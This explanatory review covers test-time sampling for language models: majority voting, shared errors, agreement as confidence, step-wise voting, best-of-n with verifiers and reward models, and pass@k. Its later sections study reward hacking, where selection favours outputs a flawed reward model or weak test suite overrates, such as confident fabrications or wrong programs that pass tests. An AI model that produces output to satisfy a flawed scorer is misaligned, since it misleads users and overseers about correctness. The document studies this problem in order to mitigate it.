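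Both models far exceeded the registered pass mark of 33 percent. The averages still rose because a few large gains outweighed many smaller losses. Chemistry had the highest share of questions harmed by voting, at 66.7 and 68.8 percent for the two models. On Qwen's 151 test questions alone, the average did not rise, with 31.8 percent correct for both one sample and the vote.

The headline figure makes voting look more harmful than it is, because it counts a question whose chance of a correct answer falls from 3 percent to zero the same as one that loses 47 points. The figure also largely reflects the models' low accuracy. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63 percent of the questions, and voting lowered the chance of success on every one of those that a single sample sometimes got right. Someone who asks one question, without knowing whether voting will help or hurt on it, still does slightly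 better on average with the vote. The harm matters more to someone who uses the vote as a safeguard on hard questions, where it can make a model that is sometimes wrong give the wrong answer consistently.

### Larger models and reasoning models

The result may not carry over to stronger models. Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25 percent expected from random guessing, and Qwen's was not much better. A more accurate model has fewer questions on which its most common answer is wrong. GPQA's wrong options are also designed to look plausible, which makes errors more likely to concentrate on one of them. Bahuguna tried to repeat the study on three reasoning models, but one was unavailable and the other two wrote such long chains of thought that comparable samples were too expensive.

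Other researchers have also found that majority voting makes reasoning models much more accurate. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, drew 64 or 128 samples per question and compared the accuracy of a single sample with the accuracy at which majority voting levels off as samples are added. The table gives both percentages for three of their five models, on one set of science olympiad questions and three mathematics contests.

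| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B | Nemotron3-30B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 33.8 → 50.0 | 29.5 → 49.3 | 9.1 → 14.2 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 58.9 → 76.0 | 70.8 → 81.0 | 27.0 → 46.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 78.9 → 90.0 | 90.2 → 96.7 | 34.5 → 57.6 |
| Brumo 2025 | 71.3 → 83.3 | 81.6 → 93.2 | 42.1 → 69.8 |

With one sample, GPT-OSS-120B answers about 34 percent of the science olympiad questions correctly, and Qwen2.5-7B answers about the same share of GPQA questions correctly. Voting adds 16 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B but under three for Qwen2.5-7B. So voting can help even when single-sample accuracy is low. The gain also depends on whether the wrong answers are spread across many answers or concentrated on one, and GPQA's four options leave little room for them to spread.

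Hong and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Compared with a single greedy answer, voting raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model from 67.8 to 82.2 percent on AIME 2024, but only from 58.8 to 63.0 percent on GPQA Diamond. With 64 samples, the right answer appeared at least once on 91.9 percent of GPQA questions but won the vote on only 63.6 percent. That gap overstates what a better selection method could recover, because 64 random guesses among four options would almost certainly include the right one.

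A cleaner test of reasoning itself holds the model fixed. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning, and drew eight samples per question on five benchmarks. Reasoning had two opposite effects on voting:

- Fewer questions were at risk. The share on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9 to 13.6 percent on average.
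- The remaining errors were more alike. On MATH-500, two wrong answers to the same question from the 32-billion-parameter model coincided 49 percent of the time with reasoning and 30 percent without it. The direction was the same in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, and it held in nine of nine when Althoubi compared only questions that both modes often got wrong.

On GPQA Diamond, the share of questions at risk for the eight-billion-parameter model fell from 47.0 to 33.9 percent with reasoning on. A vote can only do harm when p is below one half, so voting then probably does harm on no more than about a third of the questions. Nobody appears to have repeated Bahuguna's count on a large reasoning model.

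Voting helps little when a model is already right almost every time. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on the American law school admission test and found that a vote over five samples had no meaningful effect. On the April 2025 test, five of the eight already scored between 96 and 100 percent with a single sample. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, reports that using 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MATH-500 from 98 to 99.6 percent, at about 15 times the cost. Loo also argues that extra samples can make strong models worse, but the evidence is weak because a second model combined the answers, rather than a plain vote, and the smaller Gemini model was tested on only 250 questions, so a single question changes its score by 0.4 points.

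### Whether agreement shows that an answer is reliable

A vote also gives the share of samples that produced the winning answer, which looks like a confidence score. As Samanta and colleagues note, this share estimates the probability the model assigns to its most likely answer. Whether it also indicates that the answer is correct depends on how often the model assigns high probability to wrong answers.

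On GPQA Diamond, Bahuguna's two models did so often:

| Share of samples that agree | Qwen2.5-7B: majority right (%) | Llama-3-8B: majority right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 50 percent | 33.9 | 30.4 |
| 50 to 75 percent | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| 75 percent or more | 52.5 | 28.6 |

Bahuguna then used agreement to decide how many samples to vote over. The program drew eight samples, accepted their most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. This scored 36.8 percent with Qwen and 31.2 percent with Llama, practically the same as always voting over 64, but used about a third fewer samples. It isn't surprising that accuracy didn't improve, because when six of eight samples agree on a wrong answer, a vote over 64 will usually return it too.

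*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger test. It analysed 265,000 samples, 50 per question, that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was always positive, but only 0.20 to 0.59. Without being asked to reason step by step, the largest model reached at least 80 percent agreement on 77 percent of its GPQA results, and 48 percent of those high-agreement answers were wrong. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, asking for a chain of thought reduced the corresponding error rate from 39 to 28 percent. Some of the agreement came from the order of the answer options. Althoubi reports that shuffling them reduced the majority's accuracy from 50 to 29 percent.

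Yet Althoubi finds that agreement is one of the best available signals of whether an answer is correct. The usual measure of such a signal is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The entropy of the eight sampled answers, which is low when they agree, had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88 across eight models.

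These findings are compatible. Althoubi's five benchmarks range from easy to very hard, and agreement separates easy questions from hard ones well. On GPQA alone, agreement did much worse for weak models, reaching only 0.61 for Gemma-3-12B, partly because many of that model's correct answers were lucky guesses. A good ranking also doesn't show how reliable the top-ranked answers are. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that the accuracy of high-agreement answers ranges from 42 to 83 percent. Agreement is therefore useful for choosing which answers a person should check first, but a fixed rule such as "accept anything above 80 percent" needs testing on the specific model and kind of question.

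### Looking for confidence inside a sample

Another way to decide when to vote is to use the probabilities the model assigned while writing. Bahuguna tested the average entropy of the next-token probabilities over the whole chain of thought, which is high when the model is choosing among many plausible tokens. Using this measure changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points compared with always voting. An average chain had 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so the measure mostly reflected how predictable the prose was.

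Bahuguna therefore looked at the answer token itself, drawing another 12,672 samples from Qwen and comparing the probability of the chosen letter with that of the next most probable option. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the chosen letter was far more probable than any other. On 69 questions that no earlier analysis had used, the median odds in favour of the chosen letter in these samples were at least 780 million to one.

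Across all questions, about 82 percent of correct samples had confidence above odds of 22,000 to one, compared with 76 percent of wrong samples. The difference disappeared among samples for the same question, which are the ones a vote compares. This is probably because the model settles on an answer while writing the chain of thought, and the final letter only repeats it. That would also explain why weighting votes by confidence rarely helps. Althoubi tried seven such methods in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none beat plain voting by a statistically significant margin.

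If a model's answer is decided in its chain of thought, a test should intervene there. Iwase and colleagues cut each chain after three quarters of its tokens, let the model write a new ending and check whether the answer stays the same. They call this prefix consistency. Right answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science olympiad questions, right answers reappeared 66 percent of the time and wrong ones 22 percent. The gap was narrowest for the nine-billion-parameter Nemotron2, at 45 against 38 percent.

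This gap exists partly because wrong answers are scattered. In the example with a right answer at 0.3 and fourteen wrong ones at 0.05, a completely fresh sample would repeat a right answer 30 percent of the time and a wrong one 5 percent of the time. But regeneration can also add information that a plain vote lacks. Suppose 30 percent of the shortened chains always lead to the right answer, while the other 70 percent lead to one particular wrong answer four times in seven and to scattered answers otherwise. That wrong answer wins a plain vote by 40 percent to 30 percent, but it appears in both the original and the new ending only 23 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the right answer.

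Iwase and colleagues turn this into a weighted vote. An answer that appears in both endings counts fully, and one that appears only once counts for as little as an eighth. They also prove a result for questions with two answers. If r_C and r_W are the chances that a right and a wrong answer reappear, a large weighted vote is right whenever

p × r_C > (1 − p) × r_W

This can hold with p below one half, where a plain vote fails. It could not hold for such p if the program cut every chain after the same number of tokens, because the old and new endings would then be interchangeable random continuations of the same beginning, and r_W would be larger than r_C. The theorem therefore requires the cut to depend on each chain's length, although the example above, which has more than two answers, does not.

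The weighted vote came within 1 percent of the plain vote's full gain while using a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, including the tokens for the new endings. Its weights were also the best of the tested signals at separating right from wrong samples of the same question in 15 of the 20 combinations, typically with an AUROC around 0.7. This is good evidence that the chain contains information that the answer token does not. But Iwase and colleagues could compute these figures only for questions with at least one right and one wrong sample, so the figures are little evidence about questions on which all samples make the same mistake.

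### Disagreement in meaning

Plain agreement doesn't work for free text, where "Queens, New York" and "He was born in Queens" count as different answers. Semantic entropy handles this by first grouping samples that mean the same thing, usually with the help of another language model, and then computing

H = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the share of samples in group c. If ten samples fall into groups of seven, two and one, H is about 0.80. If all ten mean the same thing, H is zero. For multiple-choice questions and most mathematics, each distinct answer is its own group, and semantic entropy reduces to the answer entropy that Althoubi measured.

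Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy in 2025, as summarised by Althoubi. They drew 15 samples per question and called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all the samples had the same meaning as that answer. Semantic entropy detected other errors well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC on self-consistent errors was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Self-consistent errors show no disagreement between samples, while correct answers sometimes show a little, so semantic entropy could hardly have done better. Tan and colleagues also found that self-consistent errors stayed as common or became more common in larger models.

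### Errors that the samples share

Independent samples can still share a mistake, for instance when the model has learned a false fact. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that more sampling can reduce random variation but may leave a shared systematic error unchanged.

Suppose a model has p = 0.9 on 80 percent of two-answer questions, and a misconception lowers p to 0.1 on the other 20 percent. A tester who draws one sample per question measures an accuracy of 74 percent. If the tester assumes that p is 0.74 on every question, they will predict that a vote over 25 samples is right 99.5 percent of the time, but the true figure is 80 percent. Agreement among the samples averages about 90 percent on both kinds of question, so the tester cannot use it to detect the misconception.

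*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* estimates that a fixed preference for certain answers on each question accounts for 81 to 93 percent of the measured agreement among GPT-4.1 models on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice benchmark, but only 59 to 78 percent on AIME. On multiple-choice questions, then, each question's answer probabilities explain most of the agreement among wrong samples.

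Rewording the question or asking a different model can help, but neither guarantees independent errors. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study of financial questions by Zhang and colleagues (not the team that tested power sampling). GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten questions correctly, but 60 percent of their errors occurred on questions where at least 80 percent of the answers agreed across rewordings. The two models shared such errors 3.5 times as often as expected by chance. Ding likewise found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

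Shared errors also matter for training, because some methods use the majority answer in place of an answer key. Samanta and colleagues had three copies of a small model debate each question, then trained the model to prefer the chains of thought that ended in the majority answer. This raised the single-sample accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K from 57.9 to 77.4 percent. The method works when the majority is right more often than a single sample is, but it reinforces a misconception when that misconception produces the majority answer.

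### Voting at every step of a long task

Small error rates become serious when a task has many steps. A model that is right 99 percent of the time at each step has only about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without a mistake. Voting over complete solutions doesn't help much, since few or none will be correct and two flawed ones will rarely match. Voting on each step before taking the next can keep errors from accumulating.

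Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a vote without a fixed size. The program keeps drawing samples until one answer has k more votes than any other. With two possible answers, the winner is right with probability

P(right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The formula follows from symmetry. Each sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k can be paired with one that ends with the wrong answer ahead by k, by swapping right and wrong votes. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as probable as the second. This ratio is the same for every pair, so it is also the odds that the vote ends correctly.

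If each sample is right with probability 0.6, sampling until one answer leads by ten votes gives the right result with probability 0.98. This takes 48 samples on average, while a fixed-size vote needs more than 100 for the same reliability. The first method needs fewer because it stops early when the samples agree.

For a task of s steps, the chance of no error at all is P(right)^s. The next table shows this for 1,048,575 steps, if every step has the same p:

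| Accuracy of one sample per step | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs only a modestly larger k. The total computation grows slightly faster than the length of the task.

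The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves to solve. The player moves a stack of disks one at a time from one peg to another, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In an earlier study, reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution succeeded reliably only with up to five or six disks.

Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. They set k to 3, drew the first sample at temperature zero and the rest at 0.1. They also discarded any response that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, because they had found such responses were often confused. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The first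 three votes settled the great majority of steps, though one step took 18 rounds.

Several features of the puzzle made this easier than most long tasks:

- The prompt contained a correct strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.
- The task divides naturally into tiny steps, and each step depends only on the strategy, the current position and the last move.
- Every step has one right move, which a program can compare exactly across samples.
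- The researchers knew all the right moves in advance, so they could measure the error rate on a random selection of steps and choose the model and k accordingly.

A few lines of ordinary code also solve the puzzle. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that voting can correct errors in carrying out a known procedure, but it provides no evidence about whether voting helps find one. Meyerson and colleagues report promising but preliminary results on multiplying large numbers, where the system also had to work out how to divide up the task.

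Some errors were correlated even in this uniform task. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, no step was wrong in two separate runs. But in the full run, when the researchers also counted overlong and badly formatted responses, the first two votes were both wrong on more than the one or two steps expected if every step had the same error rate. Discarding those responses removed some of the excess, and Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between samples to reduce it further.

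The formula assumes that the right answer is the most likely one at every step, and a single exception can make the whole task fail. If one step has two possible answers and p is 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer with probability 0.23. Requiring a lead of ten would make the other steps more reliable, but it lowers the probability at this step to 0.02.

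## Picking the best of several samples

Best-of-n scores each of n samples separately and returns the one with the highest score. It can therefore return a right answer that the model reaches only occasionally, which a majority vote would discard. Unlike a majority vote, it doesn't need answers that a program can compare, so it can also be used for essays and most computer code.

A verifier scores an answer by checking whether it is correct, for example by running a generated program against a test suite. The score is only pass or fail, so sampling can stop at the first pass. A reward model estimates how good an output is, usually after training on pairs of answers in which people marked the better one. It can score advice or a poem, for which no test exists, but its score may be wrong by any amount.

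### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so extra samples can only help. Most verifiers are less reliable and can accept a wrong answer, which is called a false positive. A test suite covers only some inputs, and a language model used as a judge can miss a plausible mistake.

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 2 percent of wrong ones, and the success probability is p = 0.1. A sample is correct and accepted with probability 0.1, and wrong and accepted with probability 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. The first accepted answer is therefore right with probability 0.1/0.118, or 85 percent. On a harder question with p = 0.001, the same calculation gives only about 5 percent. If f is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, then

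P(accepted answer is right) = p / (p + f(1 − p))

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts make it likelier that the verifier accepts something, but an accepted answer is no more likely to be right on the thousandth attempt than on the first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a right answer after at most n samples:

P(right) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

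Here a is the probability that a sample is correct and accepted, and s is the probability that the verifier accepts it at all. For the two questions above, the formula gives these percentages:

| Samples | p = 0.1: right | p = 0.1: wrong | p = 0.1: nothing accepted | p = 0.001: right | p = 0.001: wrong | p = 0.001: nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 88.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 97.9 |
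| 10 | 60.6 | 10.9 | 28.5 | 0.9 | 18.2 | 80.9 |
| 100 | 84.7 | 15.3 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 83.8 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 84.7 | 15.3 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 95.2 | 0.0 |

On the hard question, a single attempt nearly always ends with no answer, so the user at least knows that the system failed. With a hundred attempts, the system usually returns a wrong answer that the verifier has accepted. For accepted answers to be right 85 percent of the time at p = 0.001, the verifier could accept only about one in 5,700 wrong answers.

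Rejecting correct answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones. With a proof checker, it only means that more samples are needed. With the 2 percent verifier, rejecting half of the correct answers would lower accuracy from 85 to 74 percent.

### Programs that pass weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on code using HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks whose original tests are known to cover too few cases. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to determine whether a program was correct. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also rounded each number down to an integer, but it passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

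Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Several weaker models would be less accurate even with unlimited attempts than GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, was with a single sample.

The share of accepted programs that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts. This is consistent with the formula, which describes a single question. Across many questions, the verifier soon accepts an answer to the easy ones, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where an accepted answer is less likely to be right. If half the questions are like the p = 0.1 example and half are like the p = 0.001 example, 73 percent of accepted answers are right after one attempt per question, and 45 percent are right after very many attempts.

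Stroebl and colleagues therefore asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong program does harm. Their estimates for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, allow a rough calculation. Each attempt had an 87 percent chance of being right on 58 percent of the tasks, and a 13 percent chance on the rest. The tests accepted a quarter of the wrong programs. One attempt then returns a right program 56 percent of the time and a wrong one 11 percent of the time. With unlimited attempts, these rise to 72 and 28 percent. The best limit is two attempts if a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, and one attempt if it does twice as much harm.

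Stroebl and colleagues found that when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the value of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested. When the penalty was low, the best limit was much higher for some models, and the researchers could not explain why. Much of the effect came from tasks with particularly poor tests, so better tests would raise the limits.

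### Newer tests with stronger models and other verifiers

Iyengar reanalysed published samples from 26 models and found that stronger models' wrong programs pass weak tests more often. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the results of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured a different quantity, the share of accepted programs that are wrong. That share can be lower for a stronger model because it makes fewer mistakes, even though they are subtler. For example, if Vicuna-7B were right 10 percent of the time and GPT-4o 90 percent, about 12 percent of Vicuna-7B's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3 percent of GPT-4o's. A developer who switches to a stronger model should still measure the verifier's error rate again.

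Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500 and GPQA questions. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. A majority vote of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, accepted more correct answers than a single call did (95.5 percent, up from 93.1) but also more wrong ones (53.4 percent, up from 50.7), and final accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, the majority vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four samples and 4.8 points with 64.

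A strict verifier can also hurt results when there are few samples to choose from. With a single attempt per problem, one coding system solved 32.5 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported in open-source software projects. Rejecting every solution that a language model rated below 0.5 lowered the figure to 25.1 percent, because some of the rejected solutions were correct and the system had no second attempt. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-rated solution worked better than any acceptance threshold that Iyengar tried.

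Submitting the highest-rated of n answers gives an accuracy that approaches, as n grows, the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores. That share may be higher or lower than the average among accepted answers. Selecting by one combined score gave the right MATH-500 answer 86 to 93 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for the judges. On GPQA, the same score was right only about 43 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 percent for a single judge. Iyengar recommends labelling a small set of samples by hand before choosing a selection method.

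### How far selection moves the output distribution

Reward models raise the same problem in a continuous form. Instead of accepting a few wrong answers, they rate some outputs too highly, and the danger grows as selection becomes more aggressive. Researchers usually measure how far selection has moved the model from its original behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the original distribution over outputs and Q is the distribution after selection,

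D = Σ Q(y) ln(Q(y)/P(y)), summed over all outputs y

The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing. For best-of-n, it has a simple formula that doesn't depend on the reward model. Describe each output by u, the share of the model's samples that score lower. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. All n samples fall below a given u with probability uⁿ, so the best of them has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The average of ln u for the best sample is −1/n, and therefore

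D = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The next table gives some values of the divergence. It also shows the chance that the selected output scores higher than a fresh sample, n/(n + 1), and the simple cut-off that would produce the same divergence.

| n | Divergence | Chance of outscoring a fresh sample | Same divergence as keeping only the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 82% of outputs |
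| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 53% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.94 | 16% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.99 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.999 | 0.27% |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Many papers had treated it as exact. The derivation above treats u as continuous, which requires that scores never tie and that no single output has a noticeable probability. Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs and the reward model prefers one of them. Best-of-n returns the preferred output with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas the formula gives 1.84 at n = 16.

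The formula fails here because most of the 16 samples are duplicates. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no output has a probability above δ. With n = 16 and δ of one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005. That limit on probability easily holds for long texts but not for one-word answers.

### Why more samples can make the answer worse

We can treat a reward model's score as true quality plus an error. Picking the output with the highest score favours both high quality and large positive errors. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth.

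Random error in the scores slows the improvement from taking more samples but doesn't reverse it. Suppose each sample's score is its quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 samples then has an average score of 2.50, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. With 1,000 samples, the average score is 4.58 and the average quality is 2.29. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that quality must keep rising in such a model, so the falls in quality it reports need another explanation.

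Picking the highest-scoring sample can lower quality if the worst errors are among the outputs that score highest. Suppose a reward model ranks 999 of every 1,000 outputs perfectly, and the quality of each equals its position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The remaining output is worthless, perhaps a confident fabrication, but the reward model scores it above all the others.

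| n | Chance of returning a worthless output | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.93 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

When this reward model selects the best of several samples, the quality of the chosen output peaks at 31 samples, and with 1,000 it is worse than with no selection. The model would still pick the better output in 99.8 percent of random pairs, so a developer who tested it on such pairs would rate it as nearly perfect.

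Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that average quality under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows. The theorem is too general. If the top-scoring millionth of outputs in the example were excellent, average quality would rise, fall, and rise again once n reached the millions. The theorem holds when quality changes direction at most once as the score increases.

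### What the measured curves look like

Human ratings of thousands of outputs per prompt would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They used this "gold" model to label comparisons, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons. They then selected outputs with a smaller model and measured the quality of those outputs with the gold model.

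As n grew, the gold score rose and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The peak is at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, quality peaks at about 147 samples and would return to its starting level only after about 24 million. The fall is slow because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n.

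Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. Using a larger model to write the outputs hardly changed where the peak occurred.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied the effect of training data more closely, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of ln M or of the divergence, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. The useful number of samples therefore grows roughly in proportion to M, but the maximum gain grows far more slowly. Increasing M from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 12 percent.

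All of these curves measure agreement with a larger reward model, which also has errors. They show how selection exploits the difference between two models, and people might start to notice a decline earlier or later than the curves show.

### Selecting less aggressively

The simplest remedy is to use fewer samples, which also saves money. Soft best-of-n offers finer control. It draws n samples as usual, but then picks one at random, with probabilities that increase with the scores:

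P(pick sample i) = exp(rᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/λ)

This is the softmax formula again, with λ as a temperature applied to whole outputs. If three samples score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the method picks them with probabilities 0.73, 0.27 and 0.001 when λ is 0.1, and 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12 when λ is 0.5. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n.

As the number of samples grows, soft best-of-n approaches a distribution that multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the output's score, and rescales. No other distribution achieves a higher average score for the same divergence from the original. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for scores between 0 and 1, the divergence between soft best-of-n and this ideal distribution is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. Lowering that bound to 0.01 takes 139 samples at λ = 0.5 but about 550,000 at λ = 0.1,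 so the guarantee is of little use when selection is aggressive.

The guarantee also applies only to the reward model's score, which may differ from true quality. Smoothing helps with quality because it limits how much an overrated output's score can raise its chance of being returned. In the example with the worthless outputs, ordinary best-of-n with unlimited samples would return a worthless output every time. Soft best-of-n with λ = 0.1 would return one only 1 percent of the time, and its average quality would be 0.89. Lowering λ to 0.03 would raise the average quality to 0.94, the same as stopping at 31 samples.

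Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, found in theory and in experiments that smoothing helps most when the reward model is poor. Smoothing also adds a second setting, the temperature, which can be difficult to tune. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) selected among 75 candidates from models that control robots. Soft selection helped modestly, but no single temperature was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every kind of scoring error.

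Khalaf and colleagues introduced Best-of-Poisson, which has only one setting, the mean μ of a Poisson distribution. For each request, it draws a number from that distribution, adds one so that there is at least one sample, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many samples. Mixing small and large values of n has much the same effect as soft selection. For the same average score, Best-of-Poisson's divergence exceeds the theoretical minimum by at most 0.007. It uses μ + 1 samples on average, but the number for any one request is unpredictable.

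In the worthless-output example, best-of-Poisson with an average of 31 samples also reaches a quality of 0.94. All three methods control how strongly the reward-model score affects which output is chosen, but none of them identifies the outputs that the reward model overrates. They work only if that strength is set correctly. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning program, HedgeTune, finds the best setting from a set of outputs with both reward-model scores and true quality scores, so someone must obtain true scores once, from people or from a more expensive model. In some of the researchers' runs, reward-model scores conflicted with true quality from the start, and the best setting was no selection at all.

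The choice of metric also matters. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge methods by how often the selected output wins a comparison, instead of by its average quality. Best-of-n is still vulnerable by this measure, but they propose a simple variant that provably removes the vulnerability. They also prove that earlier alternatives are not optimal.

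### Combining several reward models

Another approach is to improve the score itself. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, each with a different random seed, and combined their scores in three ways:

- The mean score evens out errors that differ between models.
- The lowest score protects against overrating as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the output.
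- The mean minus a multiple of the variance penalises outputs on which the models disagree.

Suppose four of five models score one output 0.9 and the fifth scores it 0.1, while all five score another output 0.6. The first output has the higher mean, 0.74 to 0.60, but the second has the higher minimum. The first output's scores have a variance of about 0.10, so subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean ranks the second output higher once the multiplier exceeds about 1.4.

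Coste and colleagues tested best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples for each of 1,000 prompts, again using a larger reward model to judge quality. They combined scores from several reward models by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or penalizing variance. All three methods improved final quality by up to about 30 percent over a single reward model. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human raters, the gain rose to about 75 percent. As the number of samples grew, quality never fell with the lowest score or the variance penalty, but it eventually fell with the mean when labels had been flipped.

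An ensemble of five requires training five reward models and scoring every sample five times. This took little compute in the main experiment, where each reward model was about a thirtieth the size of the model that generated the outputs. It takes much more when the two are of similar size. Generating and scoring all 12.5 million outputs took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics chip, so for most users the number of samples will affect total compute more than the number of reward models.

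Using the lowest score from several reward models protects against overrated outputs only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Models trained from the same pretrained network on the same comparisons may all overrate the same output, so even the lowest score would be too high. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that ensembles reduce but do not eliminate the exploitation of reward-model errors, and proposes a pessimistic correction that works with a single, unmodified reward model.

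## One success or every success: pass@k and pass^k

A reliable verifier lets a system keep sampling until an answer passes, so it only needs one correct sample. Other systems get no second chance. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by operating software, may issue a refund or cancel a booking before anyone looks at the result, and its owner needs every attempt to succeed. Two measures describe these situations. For a question with success probability p and k independent samples,

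pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

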